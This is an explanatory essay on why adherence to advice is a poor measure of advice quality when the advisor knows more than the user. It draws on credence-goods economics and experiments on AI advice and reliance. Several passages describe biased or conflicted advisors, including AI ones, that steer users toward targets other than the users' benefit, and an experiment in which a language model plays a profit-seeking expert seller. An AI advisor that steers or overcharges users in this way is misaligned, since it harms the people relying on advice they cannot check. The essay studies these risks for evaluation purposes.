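# Judging advice systems by whether users follow them or by how users fare, when the advisor knows more

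## What can be measured when an advisor knows more than the user?

In an advice system, an advisor recommends a course of action and a user decides whether to take it. The advisor can be a doctor, a mechanic, a financial adviser or a computer program. People increasingly ask AI chatbots for advice (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). An evaluator can judge such a system by how often users follow the advice (adherence) or by how they fare after deciding (the outcome). When users can recognise bad advice, the two measures should roughly agree, because users will ignore it. When the advisor knows more than they do, users often cannot recognise bad advice, sometimes not even years later, so a system can have high adherence and poor outcomes.

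### Five measures of one consultation

Suppose a woman's calf has been sore for two days, since a long flight. She describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she needs a doctor. Most sore calves are caused by strained muscles, but a few are caused by blood clots in a deep vein, which become dangerous if a piece breaks off and reaches the lungs. The chatbot recommends having the leg examined that day. At least five things about this exchange can be measured.

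| Measure | In this case | Who can observe it, and when | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User approval | She rates the reply as helpful | The chatbot's operator, within seconds | Everything that happens afterwards |
| Intention to follow | She says she will go | Anyone who asks her, straight away | Whether she goes |
| Adherence | She goes | She herself; the operator only if she books through the same app or answers a follow-up | Whether going was right, and whether she would have gone anyway |
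| Quality of the decision | Going was the better choice, given what anyone could have known that day | A clinician with her history and time to review it, days or weeks later | Luck, and the effort she spent on deciding |
| Outcome | Her health, her lost working day and her peace of mind, set against what she wanted | She herself in part; a researcher who stays in touch, after weeks or months | How much of it the advice caused |

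Approval and intention are measured by what the user says, and adherence by what she does. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI support, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Either can occur without the other. Someone may have to rely on a system she distrusts because nobody else is available, and the traveller may like the reply very much but still stay at home.

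The quality of a decision is different from its outcome. If the scan finds no clot, going was still a good decision as long as the chance of a clot was high enough to justify the trip. If she had stayed at home and recovered, she might have made a poor decision and been lucky. One outcome is therefore weak evidence about one decision, though the average over thousands of similar cases is much stronger evidence. Judging a decision directly requires someone who knows what the right one was. A researcher who sets a laboratory task knows the answer in advance. To judge the decision about the sore calf, a clinician needs the patient's history and a standard for how likely a clot must be before a visit is worth the trouble, and two competent clinicians may set that standard differently.

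A record of final decisions, even a perfect one, omits what the user did to inform herself before choosing. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a user receives advice, updates her beliefs, and then chooses how much more information to gather, which takes effort. Advice can shift her beliefs enough that further checking no longer seems worth the effort, even though the advice is not precise enough to replace that checking. Her final choice is then worse on average, although she has responded rationally. For example, a reply that called the sore calf "probably a strain" might lead the traveller to skip a call to a nurse who would have asked about the swelling. Even if her final choice is worse, she may not be worse off overall, because she saved the effort of calling. The paper recommends tracking what users look up after receiving advice, as well as what they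 finally choose.

The user cares about the outcome, but it is the hardest of the five to interpret. Most sore calves heal whatever anyone advises, so a high recovery rate among a chatbot's users would be almost no evidence in its favour. Comparing those users with similar people who received different advice or none would be more useful. The assessment also depends on whose goals define success. A hospital may count the clots its doctors found, while the traveller may also care about the day's pay she lost.

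### Search, experience and credence goods

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other does not, as when an advisor knows more than the user. Such asymmetries are common outside medicine too. *Why the Economic Aspects of Healthcare are not Unique* gives legal advice and car repair as examples, and adds that the asymmetry can run both ways, since patients also have information that practitioners lack. The traveller knows how the pain feels and what a day off work would cost her, while the chatbot has only what she typed. But she lacks the knowledge to turn those facts into a decision, and she would need that same knowledge to check the advice.

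How much the asymmetry matters depends on whether the user later learns what the advisor knew. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can establish by inspection before buying, such as the style of a dress, and experience qualities, which the buyer cannot determine beforehand, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after the purchase. A standard example is a taxi ride in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger can see that he has arrived but not whether the driver took the shortest route.

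Strictly, the terms search, experience and credence classify qualities rather than goods, and one product can have all three kinds. The size of a tin of tuna is a search quality, and its taste is an experience quality. Whether the fishing crew spared the dolphins is a credence quality, because the buyer cannot tell even after eating the tuna.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists have used "credence good" in two senses. In the first, which covers the dolphin case, the buyer knows what she wants but observes neither what she got nor any benefit from it. In the second, which the paper uses, the buyer does not know what she needs. She can see afterwards how well off she is, but not whether she received the right thing. Most expert advice is a credence good in this second sense. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors,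 Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a customer whose problem has gone away cannot tell whether the treatment was right or more than the problem required.

Outcomes can make bad advice look good or good advice look bad. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix also feels fine. Conversely, a tooth that was in perfect condition at a check-up may start to ache soon afterward, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

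Nelson observes that buyers control experience qualities mainly by choosing whether to buy a brand again. This works tolerably well for tuna, but it is a weak control on credence qualities, since a driver whose brakes were replaced too early has every reason to go back to the same garage. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) argues that customers of financial, medical and legal services cannot discipline experts by choosing well among them, and that liability rules are often hard to enforce because fraud and negligence are hard to prove. A user's return is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot or a mechanic gave good advice.

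In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) extend the classification to software. They argue that algorithms have traits of a credence good because users could not verify their quality, at least in the estimation task they studied. This does not apply to all automated advice. Someone whose app recommends an umbrella knows by evening whether it was right, and a restaurant recommendation is an experience good. The chatbot's reply about the calf mixes the classes, as the tin of tuna does. She can judge its clarity and tone as she reads it, and within weeks she will know whether the pain went away, but she may never learn whether the visit was necessary. If she rates the reply on the spot, she can base her rating only on what she can already see, such as its clarity and tone.

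### Error and conflict of interest

Suppose the advice was bad, and the traveller should have stayed at home. The advisor may have made an honest error because it lacked information or skill. Or there may have been a conflict of interest, in which the advisor, or whoever runs it, gains from something other than the user's benefit.

In medicine, as *Rival perspectives in health technology assessment and other economic evaluations* describes, a physician is supposed to act for the patient, but charging a fee for each service or selling the drugs they prescribe can give the physician a financial reason to act against the patient's need. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* stresses that expert sellers are especially exposed to this temptation because they also determine what the customer needs. In the sore calf example, the equivalent would be a chatbot run by a chain of clinics that charges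 for every visit.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that chooses a recommendation to bring the user's final decision as close as possible to a target. The target may be the truth, an imperfect estimate of the truth, or an objective of the institution that gives the advice. An honest advisor errs when its estimate is poor, but an advisor with a conflict of interest may have an excellent estimate and still steer the user toward a different target.

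Error and self-interest are not always clearly distinct. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention, but set aside, experts who differ in their ability to diagnose and experts whose diagnostic effort nobody can observe. Differences in ability are a matter of error, but effort involves both, since an advisor who saves time on the examination makes honest mistakes for a self-interested reason.

Error and conflict of interest need different remedies. Better training or more data should reduce error, but they don't remove a conflict of interest and may make it worse by giving the advisor a clearer view of what the user will accept. Changing what the advisor gains helps with a conflict of interest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, which keeps doctors from profiting from the sale of drugs they prescribe.

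A user can rarely tell from a single case whether an advisor was influenced by a fee or simply made a mistake. Many cases together are more informative, because a fee per visit pushes advice towards more visits, while mistakes can go either way. But a lean towards visits is still weak evidence of the fee's influence. A cautious, honest advisor would lean the same way, because missing a blood clot is much worse than wasting an afternoon on an unnecessary visit.

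### Adherence and the weight of advice

Adherence is the share of recommendations that users follow. If a chatbot advises 200 users to see a doctor and 150 do, adherence is 75 per cent. Whoever measures it has to decide whether a user who goes three days later, or telephones instead, has followed the advice.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) represents each case by the person's first decision, the system's recommendation, and whether the person accepts it. It treats the loss that follows from the final decisions as a separate quantity. Adherence measures only how often people accept recommendations, so the loss could be small or very large even if they accepted every one. Adherence can also include people who had already decided to do what the system then recommended, so researchers often compute a reliance level as well, which is the share of advice followed among cases where it differs from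 the user's own first judgement.

Much advice concerns a quantity, and there people tend to move part of the way. For this, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) applies to human and AI advisors alike:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say a homeowner thinks her house is worth £300,000. An estate agent values it at £360,000, and she settles on £345,000. She has moved £45,000 of a possible £60,000, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the agent, 0.5 that she averaged the two figures, and 1 that she adopted the agent's. The weight can also fall below 0, if she moves away from the advice, or rise above 1, if she overshoots it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, because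 it divides by the gap between them. If the agent had said £302,000 and the owner had gone to £305,000 for some unrelated reason, the weight would be 2.5. If the advice matches her first estimate exactly, the weight is undefined.

The formula needs a first estimate, so studies of advice usually follow a fixed order that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. As *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes it, the participant makes a decision, sees the advice, then decides again. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that without the first estimate, a final estimate close to the advice may mean either that the advice persuaded the person or that her own estimate was already close to it.

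What determines the weight? Liu and Sinchaisri model a user who combines her own estimate with the advice according to how precise she believes each to be. Let $r$ be the variance of her own estimate (how far off she thinks it could be, squared) divided by the variance she attributes to the advisor. With no other source to consult, her final estimate is

$$\frac{\text{first estimate} + r \times \text{advice}}{1 + r}$$

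and the weight of advice works out at $r/(1+r)$. If she thinks the agent exactly as reliable as herself, $r$ is 1 and the weight is 0.5. The homeowner's 0.75 corresponds to $r = 3$, a belief that the agent's valuation has a third of the variance of her own. The important word is belief. Nothing in the expression refers to how accurate the agent is, and the model leaves open how the agent arrived at the figure.

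The true value of the house is also missing, so the weight of advice is 0.75 whether the house is worth £370,000 or £310,000. The advice cut the owner's error from £70,000 to £25,000 if the true value is £370,000, but raised it from £10,000 to £35,000 if the true value is £310,000.

Adherence and related measures remain popular partly because they are easy to collect. When users accept or reject a recommendation with a click, the system records their choice automatically. Every recommendation adds a data point, so a developer can compare two versions of a product within days, whereas a study of outcomes might follow thousands of patients with sore calves to find a handful of clots. Open-ended chatbots are a partial exception because users usually act where the operator cannot see, so ratings are easier to collect there. For some operators, such as the chain of clinics, adherence is also close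 to what they sell. Finally, measuring adherence doesn't require anyone to determine what the right advice would have been, which is difficult in a market for credence goods.

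## Why can a high adherence rate go with bad advice?

Two users with the same adherence rate can end up with very different results. Suppose a pawnbroker judges whether second-hand watches are genuine. She forms a view of each watch, reads a software program's verdict, and then decides. For 100 of the watches, the verdict differs from her first view. The software is right about 60 of them, and since each watch is either genuine or fake, she was right about the other 40.

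She follows the software on 70 of the 100. If she picks the best 70 to follow, she accepts all 60 correct verdicts plus 10 wrong ones and rejects the other 30 wrong ones, which gives her 60 + 30 = 90 right answers. If she picks 70 at random, she can expect to accept 42 correct verdicts (60 per cent of 70) and reject 12 wrong ones (40 per cent of 30), for 54 right answers. At worst, she accepts all 40 wrong verdicts and only 30 correct ones, and gets 30 right. She would have got 40 right without the software, so following 70 per cent of its advice can leave her with anywhere from 10 fewer right answers to 50 more.

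### A user who cannot check the advice

If the pawnbroker has no way of telling good verdicts from bad ones, all she can choose is how many to follow. Let $q$ be the share of the contradicting verdicts that are right, and $f$ the share she follows. The share of right answers she can expect is

$$fq + (1-f)(1-q) = (1-q) + f(2q-1)$$

which rises with $f$ whenever $q$ is above one half. She should then follow every verdict. With $q$ at 60 per cent, that gives her 60 right answers instead of the 54 she gets by following 70 at random. But she should also follow every verdict if $q$ is 51 per cent, or if it is 99 per cent. Her adherence is 100 per cent either way, although she makes 49 mistakes in one case and 1 in the other. If $q$ is below one half, she should ignore the software altogether. (If buying a fake costs her more than turning away a genuine watch, the threshold moves away from one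 half, and may differ between the two kinds of verdict, but accuracy above it still makes no difference to what she does.)

Her adherence therefore shows only which side of the threshold she thinks the software is on, and she may be wrong. Psychological causes can raise adherence further, but even a perfectly careful user would behave this way.

*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) proves a version of this result for advisors who may be biased. In the paper's game, a hidden pot is blue or red with equal probability. An advisor draws balls from it and sends a hint to a guesser, who tries to name the pot's colour. An honest advisor wants the guess to be right, while a biased one wants a particular colour guessed, whatever the pot's colour. The guesser does not know which kind of advisor she has. If the hint is her only information, in equilibrium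 she always follows it, however likely the advisor is to be biased.

Following a first hint is the guesser's best policy even if only 2 advisors in 100 are honest. Each ball matches the colour of the pot with probability 0.6, and the advisor starts with three draws, so an honest first hint is right 64.8 per cent of the time. A biased advisor's hint is right half the time. With 2 honest advisors in 100, a first hint is therefore right about 50.3 per cent of the time.

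Advice that the user would have acted on anyway can also inflate raw adherence. Suppose the software also agreed with the pawnbroker about 300 other watches, and she acted on those verdicts. She has now followed 370 of 400 verdicts, so adherence is 92.5 per cent. If the shop then puts another 600 obvious fakes through the software, adherence rises to 97 per cent, though the software has changed no more of her decisions. The reliance level, which leaves out agreements, stays at 70 per cent.

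### How much she follows and how well she chooses

The reliance level still does not distinguish the pawnbroker with 90 right answers from the one with 30. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to do so. They compare the user with an imaginary rational one, who sees the same information, knows how much to trust each source given that information, and chooses between her own judgement and the advice. The comparison uses four scores:

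- The rational baseline, $R_0$, is what the rational user would score with the better of two blanket policies, always following the advice or never following it.
- The rational benchmark, $R$, is what she would score by choosing case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R_m$, is the best she could score if she had to follow the same share of advice as the real user.
- The behavioural performance, $B$, is what the real user scored.

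The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as their unit for two kinds of loss:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss is how much worse users fare because they follow too much or too little advice, and discrimination loss is how much worse they fare because they follow the wrong pieces of advice, given how many they follow.

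Suppose first that the watches carry marks which, properly read, reveal which verdicts are right. The rational pawnbroker would then get all 100 watches right, so $R$ is 100. The better blanket policy is to follow every verdict, so $R_0$ is 60 and the unit is 40 right answers. The appropriate reliance level is 60 per cent, because 60 verdicts deserve to be followed. (Watches on which she and the software agree add equally to every score, as long as she keeps the agreed answer, so they cancel out.)

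| What the pawnbroker does | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the best 70 | 90 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Follows 70 at random | 54 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Follows the worst 70 | 30 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Follows 60 at random | 52 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Follows all 100 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two rows show the risk of aiming for the right level of adherence. A pawnbroker who follows 60 verdicts at random has the appropriate reliance level and no reliance loss, yet she gets only 52 watches right. If she followed every verdict, she would over-rely by 40 percentage points but get 60 right. Training her to follow fewer verdicts, without teaching her which ones to doubt, would therefore make her worse off.

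Now suppose that the watches carry no such marks, or none that any pawnbroker could read. The rational user can do no better than follow every verdict, so the benchmark falls to 60, the same as the baseline. Both losses are divided by the unit, which is now zero, so they are undefined, but the raw scores still have values. Someone who follows 70 verdicts at random gets 54 right instead of 60, and the whole shortfall comes from following too few. So the woman who follows the same 70 verdicts is under-relying here, although she was over-relying when the marks existed.

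How to interpret a large discrimination loss therefore depends on what the rational user is assumed to know. Guo and colleagues assume she knows the features of the case and both recommendations, and has full knowledge of how these relate to the truth. The traveller with the sore calf, like most people who consult an expert, lacked this last kind of knowledge. A large loss may mean that the user overlooked information she could have used, or that only an expert could have used it.

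### What three experiments look like on this scale

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with varying amounts of help from a classifier. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often participants accepted the classifier's label, and found that acceptance and performance rose together as participants saw more information from it. On the new scale, participants in every condition that showed a label scored below the rational baseline, so they would have done better by accepting every label. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, because the participants' own judgement added little to the classifier's. This is close to the case of the unmarked watches, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI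 do better together. They also found that participants who saw the classifier's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its labels, because their discrimination loss was smaller, while the two groups' reliance losses were similar.

Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so neither had a clear advantage. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. The re-analysis confirms that people followed it more than was optimal in every condition, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People still beat the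 baseline, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. A designer who looked only at how often people followed the AI would have tried to make them more sceptical in general, and could have expected little benefit.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the algorithm's recommendation from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that predicting first brought reliance closer to the appropriate level, but slightly increased discrimination loss. These changes have opposite effects on accuracy, which may be why it hardly changed.

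These results depend on a benchmark that is hard to estimate when every case is different. No two hotel reviews are the same, so one cannot tell from the data how often the classifier is right about reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues mainly use an upper estimate, which in effect lets the rational user learn the answers from the data. This makes both the benchmark and the apparent room for improvement too large. They also computed a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. The framework covers only a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't fit a homeowner who settles on a figure between her own valuation and the estate agent's.

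### Counting four outcomes

Many researchers use a simpler measure, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set it out and apply it. Like the reliance level, it leaves out cases where the advice matches the user's first decision. Four outcomes remain. If she was wrong and the advice was right, she either changes her decision (correct AI reliance) or keeps it (incorrect self-reliance). If she was right and the advice was wrong, she either keeps her decision (correct self-reliance) or changes it (overreliance). Two ratios summarise these counts:

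$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{cases where she was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Ideally both ratios equal 1. If the pawnbroker follows the best 70 verdicts, she scores 60/60 = 1 and 30/40 = 0.75. If she follows 70 at random, she can expect 0.7 and 0.3. With random choice, the two ratios add up to 1 on average at any level of adherence, because following more advice raises one as much as it lowers the other. A sum well above 1 therefore suggests that the user can tell good advice from bad, which adherence alone can't show.

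The ratios are easy to compute because they need no model of what a rational user would know. But they judge each decision in hindsight. A pawnbroker who cannot read the marks and sensibly follows all the advice scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance. She could not have done better, yet the 0 looks like a serious failing. Guo and colleagues similarly object that counting correct and incorrect decisions gives the same weight to a case where both sources were about equally likely to be right as to one where one source was far more likely to be right.

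In von Felten and colleagues' own experiment, 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms. Each used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases and one trained mostly on dengue. The researchers selected the advice so that each tool was right in half of the 60 cases shown. With the balanced tool, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58, a little better than random choice. With the dengue-heavy tool, the averages were 0.12 and 0.75, meaning that participants adopted 12 per cent of the correct advice that could have helped them but gave up 25 per cent of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. The researchers interpret this mainly as under-reliance by people who had noticed the tool's lean towards dengue. But the two ratios sum to 0.87, below the 1 expected from random choice, so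 participants were also following the wrong pieces of advice. The sample was small, but both tools were right equally often, so overall accuracy cannot explain the difference between them.

Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary for reliance, so a figure for overreliance means little unless the reader knows which scheme produced it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used these ratios, 10 used an older scheme that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, and 2 used a third scheme based on whether the technology's influence helped the user. When a user starts with a wrong answer and adopts correct advice, the older scheme labels this "appropriate reliance", while the third labels it "beneficial over-reliance". If the user and the advice are both wrong from the start and she keeps her answer, the older scheme counts this as overreliance, even though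 the advice may not have influenced her, and the four-outcome measure does not count it at all.

### When lower adherence helps and when it does not

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports an experiment in which two interventions reduced adherence, but one raised accuracy and the other lowered it. If adherence were a good guide to the value of advice, reducing it should always make users worse off, at least when the advice is better than their own judgement.

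Participants looked at an image containing between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds they had, and guessed the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They did this for 16 rounds, each with a new image, and earned more the closer both guesses were to the truth. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches of the image and scaled up the count. Because it took patches only from the edges, while the dots clustered in the centre, its estimates were consistently too low.

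The researchers randomly assigned 1,263 people to four groups. The first group saw only the advice. The second also saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked, with the patches marked on the image. The third saw the advice and learned the true number after each round, and the fourth got both the explanation and this feedback. The table gives the average distance of the revised guesses from the advice and from the truth, in natural logarithms. A distance of 0.48 means being off by a factor of about 1.6, and 0.90 by a factor of about 2.5.

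| Group | Participants | Distance from the advice | Distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 324 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Explanation | 314 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Feedback | 312 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Explanation and feedback | 313 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

People followed the advice less under both interventions, but only feedback made their guesses more accurate. The group that received both interventions was about as accurate as the group that received neither, with no statistically significant difference. Ranking the four groups by adherence would have put the advice-only group first, although the feedback group's guesses were much better.

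Biermann and colleagues suggest that the explanation did not help because it let people detect the bias without giving them a way to correct it. Someone who learns that an estimate is too low still has to decide how much to add. In the explanation group, the biased algorithm was still closer to the truth than the average first guess in 13 of the 16 rounds, so participants would on average have gained from giving it some weight. In the feedback group, the first guesses were closer than the algorithm in 14 of the 16 rounds. Both groups received the same advice, but people in the feedback group had reason to give it less weight because they had become good at guessing.

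The improvement under feedback therefore may not show that people learned to judge the advisor. Knowing that the last image held 2,000 dots makes it much easier to guess the number in the next one, with or without an algorithm. Biermann and colleagues point out that a group with feedback but no advice would have separated the two effects, but their study did not include one.

It is also uncertain how much harm the explanation did. In the abstract of their 2022 version, Biermann and colleagues wrote that explanation "remarkably decreases" performance, but in the 2025 version they conclude only that it does not improve performance and may hurt it. The uncertainty comes from implausible answers. About 6 per cent of all revised guesses were below 100, many of them zero, and these were much more common among people who had seen the explanation. Some of the people who gave them may have misunderstood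 the task or given up. Without those guesses, the harm is considerably smaller, though still just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Kamijo and colleagues' pot game raises the opposite possibility, that users could get better at choosing which advice to follow while adherence stays the same. Their theory predicts that the guesser may stop following every hint once she draws balls of her own. She may do better to trust her own draws if the advisor changes his hint, because his evidence must have been nearly balanced and her draws may outweigh it. She may also do better to trust them if he repeats the same hint round after round, because she then has more reason to suspect bias.

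Kamijo and colleagues tested this with 262 students, who played in pairs or with a computer as the advisor. The advisor drew three balls per round, and in some sessions the guesser also drew one. Guessers who had no ball of their own and faced a possibly biased human followed about 75 per cent of hints, where the theory predicted 100 per cent. Having a ball lowered overall compliance by only an estimated 1.1 percentage points (standard error 4.3), and the share of correct guesses was 9.9 points higher (standard error 6.3). But guessers with their own ball followed fewer of the wrong hints, a change that the overall compliance rate would not have shown. The researchers describe private information as a "sanity check" on the advisor. The evidence is modest, with only about 40 guessers in each of the two groups.

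A biased computer advisor named the same colour nine times in ten, whatever balls it drew, so its hints contained no evidence about the pot. Guessers did not know whether their advisor was biased. They followed biased human advisors about two thirds of the time, and biased computers about 15 percentage points more often. This higher adherence could not be expected to improve their guesses.

### When following is evidence of value

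Adherence is a reasonable measure of advice in some cases, because people's choices can show what they value. Economists call this revealed preference. Suppose a courier uses a route app for twenty deliveries a day. She knows when she arrives, can take another road, and can try rival apps for free. If she still follows the app after a year, it probably saves her time. She may even judge the app better than an outside evaluator would, since she knows about the loading bays and the school traffic. The evaluator would need a good reason to dismiss her adherence as blind trust.

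The defence works for the courier partly because she sees results that bear on the advice. On a single trip she learns how long only one route took, but over many trips she can try both, whereas the pawnbroker may sell a fake and never hear of it again. Using advice repeatedly is no substitute for seeing results. In the dot experiment, people in the advice-only group compared the algorithm's estimate with their own first guess 16 times, and in every round their revised guesses were still closer to the algorithm's, on average, than their first guesses. This is why Biermann and colleagues liken the advice to a credence good.

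The courier also has enough comparable cases. Suppose a user learns the right answer each time she and her advisor disagree on a yes-or-no question. She needs about 100 such disagreements to distinguish an advisor who is right 60 per cent of the time from a coin toss, with a margin of two standard errors, and about 10,000 if the advisor is right 51 per cent of the time. Few people disagree with their doctor or financial advisor 100 times about similar questions. The advisor would also have to stay the same throughout, and an app may become less trustworthy after an update.

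Adherence is evidence of good advice only when the user could have done otherwise. If an employer requires a courier to take the route an app suggests, her adherence shows obedience. If she is free to choose but has no map or rival app, it shows only that the app is better than guessing. The user must also bear the consequences of following the advice. A pawnbroker who can pass fakes on to her customers may be content with software that declares every watch genuine, and her continued use of it would not show how the customers fared.

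Some evidence suggests that adherence tracks quality when people can judge it. Biermann and colleagues gave another 302 participants both the explanation and the feedback, and alternated the usual images with images whose dots were spread evenly. Sampling from the edges works well on even images, so the same algorithm was accurate in every other round. Participants followed it more closely in those rounds. In the rounds where it was biased, their answers stayed as far from its advice as those of people who had never seen it do well. But these participants learned the true answer within a minute, which patients and investors seldom do.

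Even under good conditions, adherence shows only that the advice beats the user's alternatives, not by how much. If the courier could not tell which suggestions to doubt, she should follow an app that picks the faster of two roads 70 per cent of the time as often as one that picks it 95 per cent of the time. A company that compared the two versions by adherence could find no difference between them. Very low adherence is easier to interpret, because advice that changes no decisions cannot improve any. A pawnbroker who rejects every verdict that contradicts her own gets no benefit from the software, however accurate it is. The operator can see from her adherence that the advice has no effect, but not whether she is right to ignore it.

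## How does the advisor's private knowledge turn into losses for the user?

An advisor's private knowledge is most dangerous to the user when the advisor also sells what he recommends. A garage that diagnoses a rattle and then repairs it can cheat the driver in three ways. It can do a cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one (undertreatment), do an expensive repair when a cheap one would have been enough (overtreatment), or do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). The driver notices undertreatment if the rattle continues, but by then she has paid. Overtreatment and overcharging are hard for her to spot, just as it is hard to tell that brake shoes were replaced too early.

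### The standard model in numbers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a simple version of the standard credence-goods model. A customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. She does not know which she has, but the seller can find out for free. A solved problem is worth 10 to her and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. If she does not go to the seller, she gets 1.6.

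With these numbers, the three kinds of cheating cause very different welfare losses, where the welfare loss is the gap between the total benefit the two parties could have had and what they got. Treating a big problem properly creates a total benefit of 10 − 6 = 4. Undertreating it costs 2 and achieves nothing, so the loss is 4 − (−2) = 6. Overtreating a small problem creates 10 − 6 = 4 instead of 10 − 2 = 8, a loss of 4. Overcharging moves money from the customer to the seller and leaves the total unchanged, unless customers who expect to be overcharged stay away.

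Four sellers compete for four customers, who meet them only once. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers, and each customer then picks a seller or stays away. A customer who visits a seller must accept whatever treatment and bill he decides on. She therefore decides whether to follow the advice before she hears it, and the closest thing to adherence in this market is the share of customers who visit a seller. If sellers care only about money and no rule restrains them, the prediction follows in four steps:

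1. Once a customer has come in, the seller does best to give her the cheap treatment and bill her for the expensive one, whatever her problem is.
2. Customers foresee this, so they look only at the price of the expensive treatment, $p$. The cheap treatment solves half of all problems and is worth 5 on average, so a visit is worth $5 - p$.
3. A visit beats staying away if $5 - p$ is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price that customers will accept is therefore 3.
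4. The seller earns $p - 2$. Competition pushes the price down to the lowest whole number that leaves him a profit, which is also 3.

Every customer visits a seller. On average, the customer gets 2 and the seller gets 1, for a total of 3. Honest treatment would have given them a combined 4 half of the time and 8 the other half, or 6 on average. Adherence is complete, but half of the possible benefit is lost. Customers expect the seller to cheat and come anyway, because an even chance of a cure at a price of 3 is slightly better than staying at home.

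### What verifiability and liability change

In theory, two rules could recover the whole loss. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment the seller gave, so he cannot bill for the other one. Under liability, the seller must solve her problem, but he can still give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one.

| Rule | Price of expensive treatment | What the seller does | Customer gets | Seller gets | Total |
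| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | Always gives the cheap treatment, bills for the expensive one | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 7 (cheap treatment: 3) | Gives the right treatment and bills for it | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | Solves the problem, always bills for the expensive treatment | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Verifiability protects the customer through the markups, meaning the price of each treatment minus its cost. A seller who earns more on the expensive treatment will always provide it. Competition brings its price down to 7, which leaves the customer 3. A seller who earns more on the cheap treatment will always provide that one, at a price of 3, which leaves her 2 on average. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so he has no reason to cheat. The customer then pays 5 on average for a certain cure and keeps 5, so sellers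 with equal markups win all the customers. This result depends on sellers being honest when they gain nothing by cheating.

Liability rules out undertreatment directly, so it requires no such assumption. The lowest cost of treating both kinds of problem averages 4, so competition brings the price to 5. Customers with small problems pay for a treatment they do not get, but they know the price when they come in.

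Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. They found that liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while verifiability had a minor one at best. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference, as the theory predicted. Competition lowered prices and brought as much trade as possible, but unless sellers were liable it did not make the market more efficient, so the number of transactions would have been a misleading measure of its benefit.

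### Why people do better than the theory predicts

Erlei ran the same kind of market online, with about 300 people as sellers and 305 as customers. Each participant played once under each rule, in a different group each time, so nobody could build a reputation. He then replaced the human sellers with a language model, Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finally replaced the customers too. In the rows below with a model as seller, the model was told to care only about the seller's profit. Efficiency is the group's total income as a share of the most it could have earned, including the 1.6 for each customer who stayed away.

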